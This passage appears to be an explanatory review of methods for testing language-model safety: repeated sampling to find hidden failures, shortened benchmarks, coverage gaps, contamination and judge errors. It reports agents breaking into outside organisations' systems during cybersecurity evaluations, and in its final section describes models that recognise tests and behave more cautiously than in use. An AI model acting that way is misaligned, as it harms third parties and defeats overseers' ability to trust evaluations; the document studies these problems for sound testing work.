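Running every prompt thousands of times is rarely practical, so a tester has to choose which apparently safe prompts to retry. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026), Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether a prompt's text can guide that choice. They ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times on two small models. They then ran every prompt another 150 times, which let them check any ranking of the prompts that had passed all of the first five runs.

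To rank the prompts, they trained a classifier on the results of the first five attempts, using each prompt's embedding and simple text features such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a classifier that had seen no other prompt from the same narrow risk category.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses in 5 attempts | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses in 150 attempts | 7.54% | 0.63% |
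| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 | 214 |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% | 201 (25.4%) | 40 (18.7%) |

The extra attempts hardly changed the estimated failure rate but revealed hundreds more prompts that could produce failures. Finding a model's failures on this benchmark therefore takes far more than five attempts per prompt, although five are plenty for estimating its overall failure rate.

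Retesting the tenth of prompts that the classifier ranked highest found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. Much simpler rankings did almost as well. One of them, which ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, would have found 24.0% for Qwen and 16.8% for Gemma. Most testers can therefore skip the classifier and retest the prompts most similar to known failures.

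A random tenth is a weak comparison, however. Instead of trying a tenth of the prompts 150 times each, a tester could use the same number of responses to try every prompt 15 times. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, 15 attempts have a 26% chance of revealing the failure. Testing a random tenth has only a 9.5% chance, because the sample usually leaves that prompt out. For a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time, the chances are almost equal, at 1.5% and 1.4%. It makes sense to spread a moderate number of attempts over all prompts first, and then concentrate further attempts around the failures that appear.

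The full search may also be affordable. Retrying all 4,923 prompts on which Qwen appeared safe 150 times each takes about 738,000 responses, which would cost roughly $1,100 with MiniMax M2.7 responding and GPT-4o judging. Retrying only the top-ranked tenth would cost about $110. The ranking saves more when a developer repeats the search for many checkpoints, or when each attempt is an agent task.

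Errors by the automatic judge make the number of hidden failures uncertain. When one of the two authors labelled 200 responses by hand, the judge's labels matched on 80% of them, and the author confirmed 81.1% of the failures it had flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses at random, those errors alone would produce about 84 of Gemma's 214 hidden failures. The ranking could also have learned to predict which prompts lead to responses that the judge mislabels.

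A low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe either, since about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater say that their method makes the search more efficient and cannot certify a model as safe.

### Estimating rare failure rates

Some failures are too rare to find by plain repetition but common enough to matter in a service with millions of users. Angell and colleagues estimate their rates with importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces unsafe responses more readily, collect responses from this altered version, and correct for the alteration:

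estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Here k is the number of responses, and the sum covers only the unsafe ones. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the altered model are unsafe, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no unsafe ones.

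The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary attempts but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models and outsiders can use it on open ones, but a customer testing a commercial model through its normal interface can't.

A related problem is that users will send far more prompts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the failure probability p of the riskiest prompt tends to grow with the number of prompts, and that −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time that number increases tenfold.

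For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will fail about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

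Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem but not to set a precise limit. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful response.

These forecasts require a random sample of the prompts that users will send, so a tester has to keep that sample separate from the prompts selected to find failures.

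### Varying the wording and the response

Repeating a prompt word for word is often a poor use of attempts. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Paraphrasing could change the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest paraphrase.

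This variation makes new wordings more likely than repeats to reveal a failure. Suppose half the wordings of a request never fail and the other half fail 4% of the time, for an average of 2%. Trying one randomly chosen wording a hundred times has a 49% chance of revealing a failure, because half the time the tester has picked a wording that never fails. Trying a hundred randomly chosen wordings once each has an 87% chance. New wordings do at least as well as repeats if, on average, they fail as often as the original.

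A tester can also vary the responses while keeping the prompt fixed. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found more failures as they collected more responses and made them more varied. Their method avoids completing responses that resemble one another. It found about as many failures as large-scale repeated sampling, using 8 to 29% of the computation.

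The variety also made retraining more effective. After Hajra and colleagues retrained a model on the unsafe responses from their method, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% when they used responses from plain repetition. But failures found by making a model's responses more random than usual don't show how often it would fail at its normal settings, so the tester should measure that separately.

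### Failures that only stronger models have

Jailbreak Distillation and SSP-Bench both choose prompts using the responses of fairly weak models. A small model may respond safely to a complicated request only because it can't understand or carry it out. Either method would then discard a prompt on which a stronger model might fail.

There is good evidence that many failures carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues developed their prompts using models with about seven to nine billion parameters, yet the prompts still made o1 fail most of the time. The result doesn't depend only on testing models from the same family. When they removed the Llama models from the development set and rebuilt the test, the share of prompts that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B failed changed from 93.8% to 93.6%. But all their held-out models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current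 flagship models.

Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small models that guide prompt generation in SSP-Bench with small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original and new tests ranked models almost identically. However, the same larger panel of open models guided the final selection in both cases, which weakens the evidence that the rankings don't depend on the choice of guiding models. The two sets of guiding models also differed considerably in which prompts they found difficult, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

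A successful transfer shows that strong models often fail the same prompts as weak ones. It doesn't show how strong models would do on the prompts that the weak models passed and the selection discarded. Results from the Gemma 3 family suggest that those prompts can include many of a strong model's failures. On SSP-Bench's safety prompts, the 1-billion-parameter version failed 6.2% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter version 14.5%. Even if the large model failed every prompt that the small one failed, a test made up of those prompts would have missed 57% of the large model's failures. In a separate set of tests, Deniz and colleagues found that the larger model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full.

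Using several development models should reduce the problem, especially if they include the previous version of the model being tested. A tester can also reserve part of the test for prompts that all the development models passed. If a new model fails on 3% of these prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, provided the model fails them consistently. Such a sample still can't reveal kinds of failure that are missing from the pool.

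## Measuring what the short test no longer covers

A short test can rank models almost exactly as the full suite does and still miss most of the failures the suite could reveal. Rank agreement doesn't measure that loss, so a tester has to separately measure coverage, which is the range of harms, situations and kinds of failure that a test can reveal.

### What high rank agreement allows

When no models tie, the rank agreement among n models is

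1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a model's place on the short test and its place on the full suite. Suppose ten models take both tests, and the short one swaps first with third and sixth with eighth. Four models are then two places out, so Σd² is 16 and the agreement is 1 − 96/990, or 0.903. This meets the 0.90 target that Spagliardi and colleagues used, although anyone who relied on the short test to pick the safest model would get the third-safest.

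The formula doesn't depend on what the items are about. AIR-Bench has 5,694 items in 314 risk categories, or about 18 per category. Six adaptively chosen items gave a rank agreement of 0.91, but they can cover at most six categories, about 2% of the total.

Longer random subsets cover more categories. If the categories were equal in size, 50 random items would cover about 46 of them and 300 would cover about 196. One item from each category would cover all 314, for about 50 cents per model with MiniMax M2.7 responding and GPT-4o judging. But a single item can easily miss a problem in its category. If a model fails 10% of the prompts in a category, one item has a 10% chance of revealing it, while all 18 items together have an 85% chance.

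Even the full suite's ranking is a poor way to detect a failure confined to one category. Suppose an update makes a model fail all 18 prompts in a category where it used to pass them all. Its overall score falls by 0.3 points, which may not change its rank. A short test that missed the collapse could therefore still agree perfectly with the full ranking. Only someone who ran the full suite could find the 18 failures, by checking the results for each category.

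### What a small random sample can reveal

Suppose 1% of a suite's items can trigger a particular kind of failure. The chance that n random items include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If a model passes all n items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random items | Chance of including the 1% kind | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean run |
|---|---|---|
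| 6 | 6% | 39% |
| 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

So a model that passes 25 random items could still fail on one in nine of the suite's prompts. The chance of finding the failure is also lower than the middle column shows, because that column only gives the chance that the test includes a suitable item. If the model responds unsafely to such items half the time, the 22% drops to 12%.

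Both formulas assume independent items drawn at random, so they don't apply to 25 items chosen for their high discrimination, which aren't a representative sample of the suite. If a model passes all 25, that may be good evidence that it ranks highly, but it doesn't set a comparable limit on the model's failure rate.

### Items that every model fails

Methods that select items for ranking remove items on which all calibration models agree. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass the item. With 82 models or fewer, one dissenting model lifts the variance above 0.01, so the rule removed only unanimous items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed only unanimous items.

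Most selection rules would reject these items anyway, because the items have zero entropy, no defined correlation with other items and almost no Fisher information.

Deleting an item that every model fails is right for ranking, because it multiplies all the models' safety scores by the same number and so can't change their order. But the deleted item, like item 4 in the first invented matrix, may indicate a serious risk that all the models share.

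Here is an invented matrix with two items from each of four categories.

| | Scams 1 | Scams 2 | Drugs 1 | Drugs 2 | Self-harm 1 | Self-harm 2 | Weapons 1 | Weapons 2 | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

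Drugs 2, Self-harm 1 and both weapons items have no variance. Without them, the models score 100%, 75%, 50% and 0%. The order is unchanged, so the rank agreement is 1. But the short test has no weapons items, and model A scores 100% on it despite failing both weapons items in the full suite.

The deletion can also make later rankings less accurate. Suppose a new model, E, matches A on the first six items and passes both weapons items. E scores 100% and A scores 75% on the full suite, but they tie at 100% on the short test. The deleted items became useful for ranking once one developer fixed the weapons failures.

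Small calibration groups make such deletions more likely. If each model independently has a 90% chance of failing an item, all will fail it 66% of the time in a group of four, 14% of the time in a group of 19, and almost never in a group of 72. Real models share weaknesses, so unanimous failures will be more common than this. A varied group also helps, because one model that refuses nearly everything will pass many of these items, which keeps them in the matrix.

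An item that stays in the matrix may still not reach the short test. An item that 95% of models fail has an entropy of only 0.29, so a method that ranks items by disagreement will probably leave it out. Difficulty quotas give some protection because they reserve places for the hardest quarter of items.

A simple remedy is to take the items that all or nearly all models fail, remove any that are harmless requests or have wrong labels, and keep the rest on a separate list, like the list of regression tests. The tester can run that list on every new model.

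### Models that differ from the calibration models

A short test is most useful for new models, but a new model may behave quite differently from the models used to build the test. The best evidence on this comes from capability benchmarks. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from a small number of items, usually 50, on 19 benchmarks that each had results from at least 84 models.

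One split of the models used a random 75% for calibration and the rest for testing. The other used the lowest-scoring half for calibration and the top 30% for testing. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
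| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points, IRT prediction | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average did about equally well on both splits because it uses no calibration models. With 50 items, AIPW was the only one of the other ten methods that still beat the plain average on stronger models. The regressions lost the most accuracy, probably because they pull predictions towards the calibration models' scores, and quadrupling the number of items barely helped.

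This limits the case for adding regression to Anchor Points. Regression reduces the error when a new model resembles the calibration models, but the simple weighted average is far safer for a much stronger model. The IRT prediction was much more accurate than the regressions in that case, with an error only half a point above the plain average's.

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts with the average on a random sample and corrects for a sample that happened to be unusually easy or hard:

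estimate = sample average + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the sampled items)

Here N is the number of items in the benchmark and n is the number in the sample. The predictions come from a regression that uses other models' results on an item to predict the new model's result on it. Suppose a model passes 90% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 88% on those 50 and 84% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was easier than the rest of the benchmark. The estimate is therefore 90 + 0.95 × (84 − 88), or 86.2%. If the regression predicts the same result for every item, the estimate stays at 90%.

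AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the models were stronger, but it reduced the error by only about 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. It also needs a random sample, so it can't correct the estimate from a subset chosen for high discrimination.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for similar models, three of the methods had average errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random items. These averages don't quite support their conclusion that no method beats a random sample twice as large, even for similar models. The conclusion holds for stronger models, where the average error was 4.0 points for the best method with 50 items and 3.1 for 100 random items. On a chat suite, where 50 extra items cost a few cents, doubling the sample is the easier choice.

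The study tested these methods under harsher conditions than a tester who had recalibrated recently would face, because it calibrated on the bottom half of models and tested on the top 30%, skipping those in between. It also measured score error instead of rank agreement. A method that underestimates every strong model by 13 points could still put them in the right order. The results are therefore a reason to check a short test's rankings, but they don't prove that those rankings will be wrong.

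*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) offers a partial answer by predicting missing benchmark scores and estimating how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. As a similar precaution, evaluators using a short test could estimate the full score in two or three ways and run the full suite when the estimates are far apart. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses earlier models' responses even when those models answered different items. This makes more old results usable, but the extra data may not help much with a model unlike any of the earlier ones.

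Both safety studies held out models at random and did not test their subsets specifically on newer or safer models, so their results describe models similar to the calibration ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results do not show that the same items will remain informative for future models.

The missing experiment would require no new responses. Someone could sort the models in an existing response matrix by release date, choose the items using the earlier models, and measure rank agreement and score error on the later ones. It would be worth sorting by safety score too, since newer models aren't always safer.

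Short tests can also fail on models much weaker than the calibration group, and so can full suites. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five benchmarks on 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The safety benchmarks scored safe responses 1, ambiguous ones 0.5 and harmful ones 0. Ambiguous labels were the most common, and low-quality output was one of the main factors associated with them. For example, a model that responds to a request for a bomb recipe with nonsense has neither helped nor refused.

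The ranking then depends heavily on how the tester counts ambiguous responses. Suppose model X gives 30% safe, 60% ambiguous and 10% harmful responses, and model Y gives 50% safe, 10% ambiguous and 40% harmful ones. If ambiguous responses count as half safe, X leads 60% to 55%. If they count as unsafe, Y leads 50% to 30%.

A response matrix of 0s and 1s doesn't show how ambiguous responses were scored. Spagliardi and colleagues used strict scoring, which counts them as unsafe. This may matter little for large models that write clearly, but a team choosing a small model for a phone could end up ranking candidates by fluency instead of safety. The team should report the share of ambiguous responses separately. If that share is high, the ranking is a poor measure of safety, however long the test is.

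### What the full suite never covered

Comparing a short test with the full suite can't reveal failures that the suite never tested for. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps using a grid of attacks on language models. The grid's four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful output, control of the system's tools, stolen information, and disruption of the service. Its six columns are techniques, such as persuading the model, disguising a request, or hiding instructions in outside data that the model reads.

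The three main benchmarks placed on the grid cover at most six of its 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, two of them only partly, and all four concern harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against hidden instructions, together cover the other two. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT covers no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests for service disruption or for attacks on a model's internal workings.

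The 25% figure probably exaggerates the gap, because it treats all cells as equally important. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the study's catalogue. But the 80% figure may overstate coverage, since the catalogue mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to study, which may differ from what attackers do. The audit also looked at only six public benchmarks, and private suites may cover more.

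A grid like this can help a tester decide what to cut. Iyer and colleagues write that their three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. A tester who runs both could look there for items to remove, while dropping HarmBench would leave four cells empty. Items in the same cell aren't necessarily duplicates, so the tester still needs to compare the prompts and the models' responses.

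Language coverage is another common gap. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that most evaluation is English-only, and recommends checking which languages a suite covers when using it for deployment decisions. Shortening a suite can reduce its coverage further. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped all multilingual prompts to simplify their evaluation, so their high rank agreement applies only to English.

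Tests of agents have gaps even within the risks they are meant to cover. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes SafeAudit, a program that derives safety rules from an existing benchmark and then generates new situations to check whether those rules prevent unsafe actions. An unsafe action that the rules don't prevent points to a gap in the benchmark. Across three benchmarks, SafeAudit found more of these failures than either of two simpler methods, although some environments had few left to find. The agents ran on small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not carry over to current agents.

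A larger gap became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents could use tools and take many steps, and in OpenAI's case hundreds of them took part. A list of single prompts can't reveal this behaviour. AgentHarm probably wouldn't either, because it tests whether an agent carries out a malicious task that a user requests, whereas the harm in these incidents came from how agents pursued tasks that their own testers had set.

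Shortening a prompt suite doesn't widen this gap and could help close it. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest spending the savings on broader coverage. But the money saved by running fewer chat prompts would rarely pay for a run of an agent benchmark, so the time saved may be worth more than the money.

Most suites also record little about how serious each failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks, or 79%, used the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those based the levels on prior research, industry standards or usage policies.

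Shortening a test can remove its more serious items. Suppose one item draws an insulting joke from half the models and another draws instructions for a nerve agent from the same half. Their columns in the response matrix are identical, so any method that uses only the matrix may keep the joke item and delete the nerve-agent item. A tester can prevent this by grading each item's severity before selection and keeping the more serious item whenever two have similar columns.

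### Checks to report with a short test

One figure can't describe all these losses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a decision. It scores 26 benchmarks separately on coverage, correctness, consistency, clarity and how well they last, and all 26 carry significant risk on at least one. The scores depend on judgement, and when five people assessed the same benchmark on 196 points, all five agreed on 117. But separate scores make it harder for a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

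Anyone who publishes a short test should likewise report at least four results, along with the same results for a random subset of equal length:

- Rank agreement on held-out models, and how much it varies when different models are held out. If the test is for choosing among the safest models, the agreement within that group matters more than the agreement across all of them.
- Score error, meaning the average gap between the score estimated from the short test and the score on the full suite. In the matrix with the weapons items, the short test ranked all four models correctly, but its plain averages were off by 16 points on average.
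- Recall of known failures by category. For every category in which a model failed at least once on the full suite, check whether it also failed in that category on the short test. In the same matrix, the short test caught six of ten such cases: all six outside weapons and none of the four within it. The report should also list the deleted items that every model failed.
- Rank agreement and score error on newer models, after choosing the items using only older ones. If these are much worse than the results for randomly held-out models, the short test isn't ready to replace the full suite for new releases.

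## Keeping a short test valid over time

A short test that ranks models well today can stop working within months. Developers may train on its items, the items may all become too easy for new models, and a new judge may label the same responses differently. A tester therefore needs to run other tests alongside it and have a way to detect when it has stopped working.

### A testing schedule

Developers should run the short test at every checkpoint to see quickly whether training has changed the model's behaviour. Alongside it, they should search for new failures, using different prompts each time. They should run the full suite before release and after major changes, such as a new base model, fine-tuning or access to new tools.

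Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to detect the effects of fine-tuning, new system prompts and minor updates. A short test works as a first check, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent, which is a reason to run the full suite after the short test.

Customers of a hosted model may not know when it changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one service twice, two months apart, and its labels differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% they expected from ordinary variation. Customers should therefore run the short test on a fixed schedule.

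Here is one way to spend 2,000 responses on each checkpoint. The split is only an illustration.

| Part | Responses |
|---|---|
| Short test: fixed harmful items, 20 for each of 20 types of harm | 400 |
| Short test: fixed harmless items that look harmful | 100 |
| Short test: regression prompts | 300 |
| Search: new prompts | 700 |
| Search: new wordings of prompts that have already caused failures | 500 |

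With MiniMax M2.7 responding and GPT-4o judging, this costs about $3 per checkpoint.

### When to run the full suite early

The fixed items are the best guide to whether the model has changed, because the search uses new prompts each time and picks many of them for how likely they are to make the model fail. Suppose that since the last checkpoint, the model's responses to 18 of the 400 harmful items have changed from safe to unsafe, and its responses to six have changed from unsafe to safe. If the model hasn't changed overall, both directions are equally likely, and there is only about a 1% chance of a split at least this lopsided towards unsafe, so this result should trigger a run of the full suite.

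A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate per checkpoint has roughly a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 50 checkpoints. This is tolerable for chat prompts, since running all of RedBench on one checkpoint costs about $42. Before paying for a long agent suite, the tester should read the 24 responses whose labels changed and repeat the short test. It also helps to compare each checkpoint with the last one that was run on the full suite, because a slow decline may never look large between consecutive checkpoints.

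The overall count can miss a problem in one area. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for changes in a model's tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The test detected a change that a single overall score would have missed, because only some of the tendencies had shifted.

A second trigger could therefore be four new failures within one type of harm. Suppose an unchanged model newly fails 2% of items from one run to the next. The chance of four or more new failures among the 20 items for a given type is about 0.06%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of the 20 types is about 1.2%. If the model starts failing 30% of the items in one type, this rule catches it 89% of the time. If it starts failing only 10%, the rule catches it 13% of the time, so small declines will often go unnoticed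 until the full suite runs.

The 2% is an assumption, and a tester can measure the real figure by running the test twice on the same checkpoint. The drift study also induced changes of known strength to see how small a change its test could detect. A developer could likewise make a slightly less safe copy of its model and check whether the triggers fire.

A single serious failure found by the search should trigger action if a person has confirmed it and it recurs with new wordings. The number of failures shouldn't, since the search is supposed to find them.

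### Why a short test is easier to spoil

If someone publishes a 25-item test drawn from AIR-Bench, a model trained on those 25 prompts could score 100% on it. If the model learned nothing more general, its score on all 5,694 items would rise by at most 0.4 points. This can happen without cheating, because people copy published prompts onto websites and developers train on web text.

There is little direct evidence of how much such contamination affects safety scores. Young found that guardrail classifiers did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts were also of a different type.

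Better-controlled evidence comes from capability tests. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranked 47 public models on 3,691 original items and again on paraphrases of them. The rank agreement was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The researchers also deliberately contaminated some models with items from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. One of these models fell 17 places on the paraphrased version and another fell ten, while more lightly contaminated models fell four places or none.

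This is reassuring for large public leaderboards, but less so for a 25-item test, which a developer could contaminate heavily with very little training data.

A tester can also keep a private paraphrase of each item and compare models' scores on the two versions. Rewording can make a harmful request look more or less alarming, so a drop in one model's score proves little by itself. A large drop in its rank is more suspicious. The paraphrases have to stay secret too, because a model trained on them can climb the ranking. In one test, such a model rose three places.

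Multiple-choice tests allow another check, because a model that has memorised an answer key will repeat the key's mistakes. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with 78% of the answer keys they considered probably wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They say contamination could explain this, but so could a developer tuning the model too closely to the benchmark. A tester who finds wrong keys could exclude those items from the score but keep them in the test to check for memorisation.

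### Private items, rotation and rebuilding

Keeping the items private is the simplest protection, and it keeps old and new scores comparable. But outsiders can't inspect a private test, and a leak may go unnoticed. The prompts also reach the developer whenever a tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers, so the tester may need the developer to agree not to keep them.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes the full benchmark that followed the MLCommons prototype. The benchmark combines private items with rotation. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can use one set for practice, and a tenth of it is public. The other set is confidential and provides the official grades. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

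Because both sets come from the same pool, a model that does much better on the practice set has probably adapted to it. This check needs many items. For a model with a safety score of about 80%, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets is about 1 point with 12,000 items in each, 5.5 points with 400, and 22 points with 25. The comparison could therefore miss serious contamination in a 25-item test.

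Rotation means regularly replacing some of the test's items with others from a larger bank. If the tester swaps 100 of the 400 harmful items at each release, a bank of 4,000 that includes the original 400 lasts for 36 swaps. The tester can use the 300 unchanged items to see how much of a change in score comes from the model rather than the new items, and can publish the retired items for outsiders to inspect.

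Random subsets are easier to rotate than selected ones. Two random draws from the same bank are equally good on average, but the first selected test uses the best items, so its replacement will be worse. On AIR-Bench, which has only a few highly discriminating items, the second selected set might be no better than a random one.

Rebuilding means writing a new set, for instance by running Jailbreak Distillation again with newer development models. This is the best remedy when the whole bank has leaked or become too easy, but the new scores are comparable with the old ones only if the tester runs both sets on several of the same models. For most testers, it is better to rotate items regularly from a private bank and rebuild when even the unused items no longer distinguish between models.

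### Judge errors in a short test

One wrong label changes the score on a 25-item test by 4 points, compared with 0.25 points on a 400-item test. If the judge mislabels 10% of responses, a 25-item test has a 7% chance of containing no labeling errors.

Random errors partly cancel out in a longer test, but a consistent bias doesn't, and judges can be biased in either direction. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 labels and found that the judge had missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged ten safe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, reports a check of 500 labels in which the judge had the opposite bias, missing three unsafe responses and wrongly flagging 43 safe ones. Those 43 all began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related information, such as advice on prevention. A judge that flags safe responses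 at that rate would give a perfectly safe model a score of about 86%.

The bias can also vary between models, which distorts rankings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two common judges on about 5.3 million responses to attacks. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. The gap varied even among four models built from the same base model.

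*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks on four open models. On a balanced sample of these responses, four specialised automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had called harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge correctly, so the judges would do much better on an ordinary test.

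People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses flagged by the first judge as harmful, so about 78% of its alarms were false. (The paper swaps the percentages of true and false alarms, but its counts and chart description support this reading.) Many of the responses came from attacks that try a prompt up to thousands of times, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The result is more relevant to a search for failures, where the tester also looks mainly at flagged responses.

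A person can read every response to a 25-item test in about ten minutes at the pace of the TikTok labelling study, or perhaps half an hour if the responses are long. For a 400-item test, it makes sense to read every flagged response and a sample of the others. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

### When to refit the response model

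IRT-based testing relies on earlier measurements of each item. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, hold each item's difficulty and discrimination fixed when they estimate a new model's ability. Those values can become outdated for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

When a new generation of language models arrives, the tester should compare the number of new models that pass each item with the number the response model predicts. If the two differ widely on many items, the tester should refit the response model with the new models included. Refitting usually moves the zero point of the ability scale, so the tester has to re-estimate the older models' abilities before comparing them with the new ones.

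Refitting can't make items useful again once they have become too easy for new models, so the test then needs harder items. A tester can calibrate these by giving them to models whose abilities are already known and fitting only the new items. Land and Bikel similarly estimated the models' abilities first, then held them fixed while fitting the items.

Changing the judge can change the response matrix even if the models stay the same. Shaik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B label the same responses from 16 small models. The two judges gave the same label to 75% of HarmBench responses and 81% of SimpleSafetyTests responses. Most of the HarmBench disagreements involved the "ambiguous" label. If ambiguous responses count as unsafe, their figures imply that switching judges would change about 15% of the HarmBench entries from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The effect is probably smaller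 for larger models, which give fewer ambiguous responses.

If the calibration responses were saved, the tester can adapt to a new judge by relabelling them and refitting, without running any models again. Relabelling all the AIR-Bench responses from 82 models with GPT-4o would cost about $420.

A new system prompt is harder to deal with because it changes the responses themselves. In one test by Beyer and colleagues, removing the system message from Llama 3.1 8B lowered an attack's success rate from 77% to 47%. If a new prompt makes a model safer on all kinds of item, the model's ability estimate should rise, and the tester doesn't need to refit. But a prompt can also change which items are hard, for example by telling models to refuse only medical questions. The tester can check for this by running a few calibration models with both prompts, and needs new calibration responses if the order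 of difficulty changes.

A translated test also needs new calibration. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected items from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU using a response model fitted in one language, then tested the selection in another. The median rank agreement was 0.88 when the response model gave every item the same discrimination and 0.78 with the 2PL, which lets discrimination vary between items. The simpler model is therefore safer until a tester has responses in the new language.

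### Models that behave differently when tested

All of this assumes that a model behaves during a test as it does in use. A model that recognises a test could refuse everything, then comply with the same requests from ordinary users. A short test that never changes may be especially easy to recognise.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether IRT can expose this. They gave models a system prompt saying that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in "uniform" runs, while in selective runs it applied only to the model's weakest type of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They tried three versions of the prompt on 196 HarmBench items.

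The first check looks for improbable patterns of responses. Suppose a model has a 95% and a 90% chance of passing two easy items, and a 20% and a 10% chance of passing two hard ones. The chance of passing only the easy items is about 62%. The chance of passing only the hard ones is 1 in 10,000, although the safety score is 50% in both cases. The check adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all items and compares the total with what is normal for a model of that ability:

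fit = (observed total − expected total) / standard deviation of the total

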